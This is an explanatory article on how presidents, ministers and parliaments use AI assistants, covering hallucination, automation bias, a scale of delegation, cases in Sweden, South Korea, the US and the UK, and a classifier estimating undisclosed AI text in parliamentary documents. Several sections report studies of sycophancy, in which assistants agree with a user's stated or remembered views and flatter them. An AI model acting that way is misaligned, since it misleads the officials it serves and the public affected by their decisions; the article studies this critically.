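# Rules and norms for elected officials using AI assistants in governing

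## What does it mean for an official to use an AI assistant in governing?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or similar tool, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and drafts text on request. Presidents, ministers, legislators and judges use these tools much as other office workers do, to tidy a letter or summarize a long report. Some also consult them on matters of state, which has caused public controversy in Sweden, South Korea and other countries. A minister who has an assistant correct a speech's grammar and one who asks it whether to raise a tax are both using AI in governing, but few people would object to both for the same reasons.

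### How an assistant produces an answer

Every AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a short guide for policymakers, describes three stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples and so learns the structure of language. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller datasets to improve its performance on particular tasks. In the last stage, called alignment, they adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

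The question or instruction an official enters is called the prompt. The software splits it into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts these into numbers. The model uses the numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far reads "The largest cost of running a small hospital is", the token "staff" might get a high probability and "energy" a lower one. The software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. Because of this random choice, the same prompt can produce different answers.

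The Policy Innovation Lab's *SU team develops principles for AI use in government*, an article from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, contrasts language models with search engines, which retrieve source material. A language model predicts a likely sequence of words, and its output can be fluent and persuasive without being true. Some assistants run a web search and feed the results to the model, but the model still generates the answer token by token.

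Answers can vary with the wording of a question as well as by chance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removed the random draw and gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several phrasings with the same meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case, rephrasing changed whether the answer was right or wrong for 23% of questions. These models are now old (the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1), and there is also contrary evidence. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, reworded 262 prompts and found the models' choices robust, but warned that other rewordings might still matter. An official can't know beforehand which questions are sensitive to wording, but asking twice in different words is a quick check.

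The model also processes text that the official never typed. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company or body that runs the assistant, and users usually do not see it. It might instruct a parliament's in-house assistant to stay neutral between parties, or a commercial one to be warm and encouraging. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's assistants commonly save facts about a user as plain text and paste them into the system prompt of later conversations. An assistant that has helped a minister with campaign speeches may therefore process a later question about hospital funding along with a note on the minister's politics.

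Such notes can change the answer. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They entered the opinions through its memory or custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new sessions. The answers matched the politics those opinions implied. They used "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. This was a small qualitative study of one model, GPT-4o, and its result may not hold for others.

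Models differ in how readily they side with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this for personal advice, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 US college students. Adding a memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change in GPT 5.1. Factual accuracy also varies between versions. On one set of factual questions tested by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 38%. Companies also update their assistants after release, so two ministers can put the same question to the same product a month apart and get different answers, and neither may be able to tell why.

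### Hallucination, sycophancy and automation bias

A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that an assistant presents as fact. Suppose an adviser in an education minister's office asks for evidence on later school start times. The assistant returns four studies, but it has invented one of them, an evaluation by a neighbouring country's ministry with a title, a year and a percentage.

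*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to how models are trained and tested. One model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score. Models are most likely to get rare facts wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Much of what a ministry needs to know is similarly rare, such as a district's caseload or the findings of a minor inquiry.

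Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a mathematical argument that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, alongside evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty. The two are compatible, because a model that cannot always be right could still flag its doubtful answers more often. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how tests are scored to reward this.

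Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with the user or with the view implied in the question. For example, a minister might write that smaller classes are obviously the best use of next year's money and ask for an assessment. A sycophantic assistant agrees at length and gives the contrary evidence one sentence. If a colleague then tells it the opposite, it agrees just as warmly.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured sycophancy in six models by comparing their answers under positive and negative pressure from the user, and found more of it when users committed more firmly to a view. This is a problem for politicians, whose job involves stating views firmly. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model work out what its answer would be under the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero. Users have difficulty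 noticing sycophancy unaided. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less checking than it needs. Suppose an education ministry has 60 bids for school repairs, and an assistant ranks them by urgency. Earlier rankings looked sensible, so the official in charge approves the top 20 without opening the files. The official misses a school with a failing roof, which the assistant ranked 41st because it misread the date of an inspection.

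The evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, is more mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an international review of research, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. But many such experiments use people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the effect was weak or absent where experts did their own kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to the bias than the general public. Ministers, like experts, have a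 stake in the outcome, but a minister with 30 papers to clear in an evening may also find checking a nuisance, and it is hard to say which matters more.

### Five steps from grammar to decision

How much this matters depends on what the official asks the assistant to do. The table sorts uses into five steps by how close the assistant comes to making the decision. The example requests come from an invented case in which a health minister must decide whether to close a 40-bed hospital in a rural district.

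| Step | What the assistant does | A request about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correcting language | Improves the wording of a text the official wrote | Correct the grammar of this letter to residents |
| 2. Looking up facts | Supplies a specific piece of information | How long is the drive to the next emergency department? |
| 3. Summarising evidence | Selects and condenses a body of material | Reduce these 1,200 consultation responses to two pages |
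| 4. Proposing or ranking options | Sets out courses of action, perhaps in order of merit | List the options for the site, best first |
| 5. Settling the matter | Supplies the answer that becomes the decision | Should the hospital close? |

At the first step, the minister has already made the decision and written the letter, and the assistant corrects it. Little can go wrong, but changing "we hope to keep the ambulance station" to "we will keep the ambulance station" creates a promise.

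At the second, the assistant gives the drive as 35 minutes when in winter it takes 55. This is a plain hallucination that could change the decision, but one call to the ambulance service would reveal the error.

A summary is harder to check, because judging what it left out requires reading the originals, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A two-page summary of 1,200 responses must leave out nearly everything in them. If it opens with the hospital's deficit and gives farm accidents a single line, every sentence may be true, but the minister will still form a different impression than a colleague who read the responses.

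At the fourth step, the assistant lists closure, a day clinic, a merger with the neighbouring district's hospital and full refurbishment. The minister still chooses, but an option missing from the list, such as surgeons visiting in rotation from the regional hospital, may never be discussed. The length of the list also matters. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), which grades how work is divided between people and AI, distinguishes between many AI-aided options, a few and only one, and the human keeps the right to decide in each case. With only one option, the minister can only accept or refuse it.

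At the fifth step, the minister asks whether the hospital should close, reads that it should, and signs the order without weighing the matter. This is delegation, which means letting the AI system settle a matter that the law assigns to the office-holder. A minister who asks the same question but treats the answer as one opinion among several, and then decides on grounds she can defend as her own, is still at the fourth step. A minister who always takes the first item on a ranked list has reached the fifth, even if she never asks for a decision. A transcript may therefore not show whether a minister delegated the decision.

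The boundary is therefore a matter of degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) expresses this as a formula for organisations, in which the recommendation carried out is a weighted average:

carried out = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

The reference is a recommendation from an independently validated process. The weight α is 0 when the organisation ignores the AI system and 1 when it delegates fully to it. The formula suits a budget figure better than a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to close a hospital. In such a decision, the weight is reflected in how much contrary evidence the minister would need before departing from the assistant's answer, and she may not know how much that is.

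There is some support for treating the last step as special. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) divides tasks into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and concludes from earlier research that automating the decision brings fewer benefits, more problems and less acceptance than automating the other parts. Fourie and colleagues draw the line much earlier, roughly between the first and second steps, where the assistant's role moves from expression to substance. Neither line measures how much harm a mistake could do, since a wrong journey time at step two can lead to deaths while a bad list of options may waste only an afternoon.

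### The office-holder, the staff and the agency

A minister may never use the assistant directly. In a large office, an adviser is more likely to use it to produce a two-page summary, which then looks like any other briefing. A minister who doesn't know that an assistant wrote the summary has no particular reason to ask what it left out. Office-holders have always relied on staff to select and condense information, but an adviser can explain a choice when asked and will bear some blame for a bad one. Fourie and colleagues therefore want a named person to answer for each decision to which a language model contributes.

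An agency system is AI that a public body builds into a standing procedure, such as software that scores every hospital in the country for possible closure. An official's private question to an AI assistant falls outside any such procedure. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) uses a classification that covers both systems that make a recommendation to a human decision-maker and systems that act without human intervention. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that agencies are often more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may drift from their original goals, so administrative law already sets terms for what power others may delegate to them. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), accurate results are not enough to justify an agency's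 power, because that power rests on governing through rules and reasons. An agency system matters to elected officials chiefly when a minister has to answer for its results.

### Ministers, legislators and judges

The same use also means different things in different branches of government, because their members owe different duties. Ministers in a parliamentary system answer to parliament for their decisions, and an elected president answers directly to the voters, so whoever closes the hospital must be able to defend the closure in public, whatever helped to produce it. Legislators voting on the hospital's budget have more freedom. Short of taking a bribe, they may vote for any reason they like, including party loyalty, a letter from a constituent or a hunch, and they need not state it. Voters who think the reason was a bad one can remove them at the next election. Judges, most of whom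 never face an election, have the least freedom. If residents challenge the closure in court, the judge must decide independently of outside influence and give reasons that the parties can examine and a higher court can review. A judge who lets an assistant choose the winner has therefore not done the job at all, whereas a legislator who lets one choose how to vote may only be doing the job badly.

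## What happened when presidents and prime ministers consulted chatbots?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, four leaders drew criticism over the use of chatbots: Ulf Kristersson of Sweden, Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, Donald Trump of the United States and Andy Burnham of the United Kingdom. Kristersson asked for second opinions, Lee asked about the law, and Trump reportedly asked for a forecast. An aide to Burnham asked about the wording of a speech. Nobody has shown that any of the four let a chatbot settle a decision.

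### Sweden: a second opinion

In August 2025 Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral. He used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. He said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. He volunteered this information, apparently without expecting it to cause trouble.

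Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned against giving chatbots sensitive information. An editorial in the newspaper Aftonbladet accused Sweden's prime minister of falling for the "oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that a chatbot cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and only reflects the views of the people who built it. She also feared that relying on it for simple things would lead to overconfidence in it for harder ones. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said, and newspapers in several countries repeated the line.

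Kristersson's spokesperson, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea. This partly answers Fischer-Hübner. But a prime minister who asks a chatbot how other countries raised the retirement age still tells a private company what he is thinking about, even though the question contains nothing confidential.

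Dignum's objection applies to some of Kristersson's questions more than others. "What have others done?" is a request for facts, which his staff can check. Asking whether to think the complete opposite is closer to seeking a political judgment, but it is sensible because it can counter an assistant's sycophancy. A prime minister surrounded by loyal staff might get more from that exercise than most people. Ministers have also always taken advice from unelected people, so the absence of a mandate can't be the whole objection. Kristersson gave no example of a specific question or answer, however, so neither his critics nor his defenders could tell whether he was using the chatbots well.

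Sweden's parliament re-elected Ulf Kristersson as prime minister on 30 November 2026, in its third vote on the post since the September election, according to B.T.'s *Ulf Kristersson er blevet valgt som statsminister* (2026). He leads a government of four centre-right parties. Using chatbots did not end his career, but we can't tell from the result whether it cost him any votes.

The rules around him have tightened. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Sverige blokkerer ChatGPT og Claude i departementene*, reports that the Swedish ministries blocked ChatGPT and Claude in November 2026 and told employees to use approved tools. The block covers the browser versions on work computers, according to *Suedia interzice utilizarea ChatGPT şi a modelului Claude pe computerele de serviciu*, a Romanian news item from Actualitatea prahoveană. Such a block addresses the security objection on government computers but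 not on private phones. It also doesn't resolve Dignum's complaint, since approved assistants are unelected too.

### South Korea: "I asked Gemini"

The South Korean case began with a dispute about who may sit in on Cabinet meetings. The government had just divided the work of the old Prosecutors' Office between a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency (SCIA), which investigates, and a new Prosecution Service, which brings charges. On 20 October 2026 the SCIA's first head, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee. Heads of investigative bodies had by custom stayed away, although Lee had wanted them there since January (Yi 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Opposition politicians objected that the SCIA's head should not attend because the agency might have to investigate the president, his party or his officials.

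Lee answered the next day on X, the social media platform, with a long post headed "I asked Gemini". It contained answers from Google's AI assistant, with a list of legal provisions. 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026), a Korean news report, sets them out:

- Article 66(4) of the Constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president.
- Article 11 of the Government Organization Act gives the president supervision over administrative agencies.
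- Article 12(4) of the same act, as the post described it, covers heads of important agencies who sit in on Cabinet at the prime minister's designation.

Besides citing provisions, the Gemini answer that Lee posted described the case against attendance as "unconstitutional" obstinacy and as "sophistry" that flatly denied the president's power of supervision, according to *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026). Lee presented this language, which one would expect from a party spokesman, as the finding of a neutral tool.

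Opponents soon put questions of their own to Gemini. Yi's account of the following days gives several results:

| Who asked | Subject of the question | Answer, as the politician reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae Myung, president | Objections to the agency heads' attendance | The objections contradict the Government Organization Act |
| Kim Jae-won, People Power Party | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in neutral investigation | It could create a perception of compromised independence |
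| Yoon Sang-hyun, People Power Party | The SCIA head's participation | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Na Kyung-won, People Power Party | Presidential supervision of the agencies | It could threaten their neutrality |
| Jang Dong-hyeok, leader of the People Power Party | Lee's own criminal trials, halted since he took office | They should resume |

Yoon cited his answer in a parliamentary audit, so within days a chatbot's output moved from a social media post to formal scrutiny of the government. Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked "why not just replace the president with Gemini?" Yoo Seong-min, a former People Power Party lawmaker, said the president should not have put such a question to an AI system at all, and feared for the independence of investigations and indictments, as reported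 by 이 (2026) in *李대통령 '제미나이' 인용 SNS에…유승민 "정상 아니다"*.

Another criticism, set out by 이 (2026) in *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, was that the president had relied on a private company's chatbot in a dispute over the limits of presidential power, where a formal legal review or an official interpretation would be expected. A government legal office puts its name to an opinion, has to address the arguments against it and will be embarrassed if it soon contradicts itself. It should also give an opposition politician the same answer to the same question. There is no such assurance with Gemini, as the opposition had just demonstrated.

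Lee defended himself on 22 October. According to Yi, Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were contradicting basic logic and facts. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that Lee had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI system how to govern. Sung also pointed out that Lee had publicly taken the same position at the 13 October Cabinet meeting (성, 2026, *靑 "李대통령, AI에 국정 물은 것 아냐…헌법·법률 팩트 확인"*).

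The chronology supports the office on one point. Lee had called for attendance since January and repeated the demand a week before the post, so Gemini did not make the decision and probably didn't influence it. Lee used the assistant afterwards to defend a position he already held. An official who does this delegates nothing to the tool, but uses its apparent neutrality to support an argument he would make anyway. The office's description of this as checking facts is harder to accept, because "sophistry" is not a fact about the law. If Lee had only wanted to show what the Government Organization Act says, he could have posted its text.

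### What a statute could settle, and what it could not

The dispute raised at least three legal questions, all of which a lawyer could answer without a chatbot. One is whether the president has authority over the two agencies. The provisions Lee cited suggest that he does, and his opponents' main complaint was not that he lacked it. Another is whether the head of such an agency may lawfully sit in on Cabinet meetings. That depends on the exact wording of the act and of any rules made under it. Anyone can look up that wording, and a careful official would, because an assistant can cite a real article and misstate its contents.

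The third legal question is whether the law requires the agency heads to attend, or forbids leaving them out. The posted answer got this wrong, or at least went much too far. The power to invite the heads does not create a duty to invite them. If arguing that the heads of investigative bodies should stay away were unconstitutional, the earlier custom of keeping them away would have been unconstitutional too, and nothing in the provisions Lee listed implies that. Lee made a similar leap in his own defence. He said that abandoning supervision of state affairs would violate the Constitution, but a president can supervise an agency without having its head attend.

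The remaining question, and the one people were really arguing about, is whether the agency heads should attend. The statute permits a range of arrangements, one of which had become the convention. The convention makes sense because an investigator who regularly sits in on meetings chaired by the president may find it harder to open a case against the president's friends, and the public may suspect this even if it isn't true.

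Lee made a respectable reply to this without Gemini. 세계일보's editorial *AI에 물어 중수청장 국무회의 참석 옹호한 李 대통령* (2026) quotes another post, in which he noted that the heads of the forest service, the fire agency and the coast guard all attend cabinet meetings, and argued that treating investigators as special was a bad practice that needed correcting. He also argued that keeping agency heads out of public meetings would not make them neutral. The comparison is imperfect, since the forest service is unlikely to investigate a president. But an opponent can answer this argument, and it would have made a better first post.

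Most of Gemini's answers no longer contradict one another once the legal question is separated from the question of propriety. The law may well put the agencies under the president, and their heads' attendance may also make the public doubt their independence. Lee asked about the law and Kim Jae-won about public doubt, and each got an answer to his own question. Yoon's answer, that regular attendance is inappropriate, comes closest to a contradiction, but it concerns propriety rather than legality. Some of the disagreement may also have come from chance or from stored notes about the users rather than from biased questions. Checking this would require the full prompts and several runs of each.

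The opposition's exercise worked as satire and as a warning, but it was no better than Lee's post as evidence about investigative neutrality. If a leading question can get a president the answer he wants, it can do the same for the leader of the opposition. Jang's report that the trials should "of course" resume has no more legal weight than the answer about Cabinet.

### United States: a question about Venezuela

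Trump has said very little about his own use of AI. When reporters on Air Force One asked him about it in September 2026, he said, "I use AI. Yes, I do." Asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, points out that these remarks do not reveal whether he consults chatbots on policy. He may have meant the AI-generated pictures he likes to post.

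*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a profile published by TIME magazine on 1 October, gives a much more specific account. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage. In December 2025, Elon Musk came to the Oval Office for a meeting that neither side made public. Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and his legacy. At the time, he was ordering missile strikes on boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month. Officials told the magazine that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

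The account of the conversation depends on one unnamed witness. Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI controversies, noted in *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) that TIME carried no response to the account from the White House, Musk or xAI. According to the witness, Trump asked for a forecast of public opinion, and the reported reply contains no recommendation.

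Later coverage made larger claims. Euronews raised one as a question in *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026), and the technology site TechCrunch ran a headline saying that Grok had reportedly "encouraged" the capture. There is no evidence for either claim. Foreign policy officials had been calling Maduro unpopular for years, and an operation of this kind takes a long time to prepare.

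The forecast could still have mattered, because expecting crowds to cheer makes a raid look less risky, and a president who thinks the forecast came true may trust the next one more. But one success is weak evidence, especially when so many people would have predicted the same thing. It is also unclear whose celebrations counted as the success. TIME wrote of celebrations in the streets, while the Democratic lawmakers who took up the story mentioned celebrations by exiled Venezuelans in the United States, whose views may differ from those of people in Caracas.

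Those lawmakers were Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight Committees of the House of Representatives. They wrote to Trump on 28 October, in a letter published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026). They asked whether he had really been soliciting Grok's advice on his official duties. If so, they argued, every prompt that he, his staff or his advisers had entered for official purposes belongs to the United States, along with the answers, and the law on presidential records requires the White House to preserve it all. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok. (Whether the public could ever read such records is a separate matter.)

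Raskin and Garcia complained that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before a military operation, and so had let a manipulable and error-prone technology into foreign policy. As evidence of error, they cited a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship over a suspected nuclear cargo when officials found that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They also cited a Bloomberg investigation that partly blamed overreliance on AI for a US strike on an Iranian school in which at least 123 children died. Neither case involves Trump's own questions, and The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), carrying a report by the news agency AFP, notes that neither establishes any role for Grok. The complaint about Congress is also only loosely connected to AI,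 since Trump would equally have bypassed Congress if he had consulted a general instead.

Their security objection is stronger than it first looks. If TIME's source is right, Trump's question about Maduro's capture was itself sensitive, because anyone with access to the conversation could have learned weeks ahead that the president was considering it. That knowledge was worth money. The letter mentions a US soldier who allegedly used classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, and prosecutors charged him in April 2026. Kristersson's spokesperson had said that nothing sensitive went into the chatbot, but that assurance means little when the subject of a question is itself secret.

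Finally, they pointed to the people who control the tool. Musk had already had Grok altered to stop it giving what he regarded as politically correct answers, and in July 2025 it produced posts praising Hitler. The letter adds that Musk has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's government. None of this shows that anyone adjusted the answer about Venezuela. Unusually, though, according to TIME, the chatbot's owner was in the Oval Office while the president used it. A lobbyist who brought his own adviser for the president to question for hours would attract suspicion even if all the adviser's answers were sound.

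The two Democrats wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They asked about record retention, contracts with AI companies and cybersecurity safeguards, among other things (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). As members of the minority, they could not compel a briefing. They would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). That may explain why they concentrated on preserving the records for later.

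The White House did not immediately respond to AFP. The news site Politico, which obtained the letter first, quoted an official saying that the administration preserves all records the law requires it to keep. That statement does not confirm or deny the conversation with Grok, or make clear whether the White House considers such a chat a record. If Trump used Musk's phone or account, there may be nothing on a government system to preserve.

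### United Kingdom: a speech on a train

On Friday 13 November 2026, an aide to Burnham was on a train, asking ChatGPT how to make the prime minister's upcoming speech to the Welsh Labour conference in Cardiff "a little more emotive", Lloyd (2026) reported for the Press Association in *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*. A fellow passenger photographed the aide's screen, and the Mail on Sunday published the pictures two days later. Burnham is not known to have used a chatbot himself.

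A Downing Street spokesperson responded that "the PM writes most of his own speeches" and that the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft. New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026) carries a Press Association report that none of ChatGPT's suggestions reached the final speech. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) notes that the statement did not identify who had written this draft.

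There is a little evidence against the denial. Макс Консалтинг's *The Mail on Sunday* (2026), a short Russian-language summary of the newspaper's story, reports that ChatGPT recommended mentioning working men's clubs, choirs and other social infrastructure in connection with the loss of industry, and that Burnham did speak about the effects of Margaret Thatcher's policies in the 1980s. This proves very little, because a Labour leader addressing a Welsh audience would probably bring up Thatcher and closed industries without help. A proper test of the denial would compare the draft, the chat and the speech as delivered.

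This is the least serious of the four cases. A party speech is not an act of state, and asking for more feeling in a text somebody has already written is close to asking for better grammar. The most obvious security lapse was a familiar one, a screen that a stranger could read. Yet Downing Street stressed that Burnham mostly does his own writing and that nothing from ChatGPT survived into the speech, rather than saying that the aide had done something ordinary. That defence makes sense only if using the suggestions would have been embarrassing, and perhaps it would have been. People expect a politician's emotion to be the politician's own, and they may mind if it is borrowed more than they would mind a borrowed statistic.

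### How each use came to light, and what openness cost

Kristersson and Lee told the public themselves. A witness talked to a magazine about Trump, and a stranger on a train exposed Burnham's aide with a photograph. None of the four cases first became public through a routine disclosure or a request for official records. What the public learned depended on whether leaders and officials chose to talk, and on chance. Other leaders presumably use chatbots for similar purposes without the public knowing, so these four cases are little evidence of how common the practice is.

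Leaders who revealed more about their chatbot use gave critics more to attack. Kristersson disclosed that he regularly used chatbots but not what was in the exchanges, so his critics had to argue about chatbots in general. Lee published the chatbot's answer, and within days his opponents had repeated the experiment and publicized their results. He and his office then had to spend a day explaining that he was not governing by chatbot, and his opponents used the dispute to bring up his suspended trials again. Trump refused to say anything, which did him almost no harm that day.

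Lee's openness benefited the public more than it benefited him. Because he published his answer, anyone could see which parts were law and which were abuse, and could check the provisions. Trump's silence left a single anonymous account of his conversation with Grok, which nobody outside the room can test. His silence may have hurt him too. If the exchange was as brief and banal as it sounds, a transcript would probably have been less damaging than a month of headlines about whether Grok had sent American troops into Caracas.

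Candour was only part of Lee's trouble. He also had a personal interest in the subject he chose, because the agencies involved might investigate his government, and the answer he published insulted his opponents. A plainer post quoting two articles of a statute might have drawn little notice. Less powerful politicians have admitted to using chatbots in tamer ways. Han mentions Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator who told The Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. This is arguably a more substantial use than adding emotion to a speech.

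None of the four leaders lost office over a chatbot. The leader who showed the answer he got had to defend it for days, while the one who refused to explain himself faced a letter from lawmakers who could not make him reply. These cases probably encourage other leaders to keep using AI assistants but stop talking about it, which does not serve the public well.

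## How much AI-written text reaches parliaments, and is it declared?

In early 2026, about 13% of written ministerial statements to the UK Parliament probably contained at least one paragraph that an AI assistant had written or heavily edited. In Sweden's parliament, the figure for members' motions was 8% or 9%. None of these texts carried a declaration of AI use. The estimates come from analysing the language of the texts, so they are better evidence of how common AI use is than single cases revealed by a leak or a photograph. But they have a wide margin of error and can't show what anyone asked the assistant to do.

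### A classifier that adds up words

Both figures come from *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026). For Britain, the researchers studied written statements, which ministers publish in Hansard, the official record, instead of speaking in the chamber. For Sweden, they studied motions, in which members of the Riksdag, the country's parliament, put forward proposals. They avoided transcripts of speeches because they needed a model to produce good imitations of the texts, and it is hard to make one imitate spontaneous talk.

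The human-written examples were 1,400 texts from each country, dating from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. For the AI examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite condensed each text into a summary and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary alone. An aide might use AI in a similar way to expand a few bullet points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote half of the AI texts in the British set.

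The classifier, a program that sorts texts into two groups, uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each has a weight, which starts at:

weight = (count in AI texts − count in human texts) / (count in AI texts + count in human texts)

A word that occurs 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts at 0.5. One that occurs only in human texts starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights over many rounds, lowering those of words in human texts that the program wrongly flagged and raising those of words in AI texts that it missed. To judge a new text, the program calculates:

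score = constant + sum of (weight × number of occurrences)

It labels the text AI-written if the score is zero or more, and human-written if it is below zero.

One AI-written sentence in the study, about Britain working with its partners for peace and prosperity, scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which human drafters prefer, lowered the score to 8.8. Replacing several more words with synonyms lowered it to 2.9, which still counts as AI-written. A human paragraph about a whaling conference scored −11.8 even though it contained "constructive", a word more typical of the AI texts. The method is therefore more reliable than counting stock phrases, which the magazine Pimlico Journal did with MPs' speeches, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*. On paragraphs not used in training, the classifier was right 95% of the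 time in English and 97% in Swedish.

### From flagged texts to an estimate

The researchers then ran the classifier on 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. They first scored each text as a whole, then scored its paragraphs separately and flagged the text if at least one looked AI-written.

| UK statements | Whole text flagged | Any paragraph flagged | Swedish motions | Whole text flagged | Any paragraph flagged |
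|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The top row for each country shows how often the classifier mistakes human writing for AI, because almost nobody in a parliament was using a language model then. Scoring whole texts produced one false alarm in each country, but it can miss a single AI paragraph pasted into a human statement. Scoring by paragraph can catch that but produces more false alarms. The average British statement has about 12 paragraphs, so a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per paragraph would add up to roughly 2.4% per statement.

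These false alarms have to come out of the 2026 figure. Suppose that the classifier catches every text with an AI paragraph and wrongly flags 2.4% of the rest. If the true share is *p*, then:

15.5% = *p* + 2.4% × (1 − *p*)

Solving this gives *p* = (0.155 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024), or about 13%. The same correction turns Sweden's 9.4% into about 8.5%.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. The classifier surely misses some AI text, especially text that a person has reworked. If it caught only 70% of AI texts, the British share would be about 19%. The false-alarm rate may also have risen. The classifier flagged 3.5% of British statements in 2022, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes too, because ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. Using 3.5% as the false-alarm rate lowers the estimate to about 12%.

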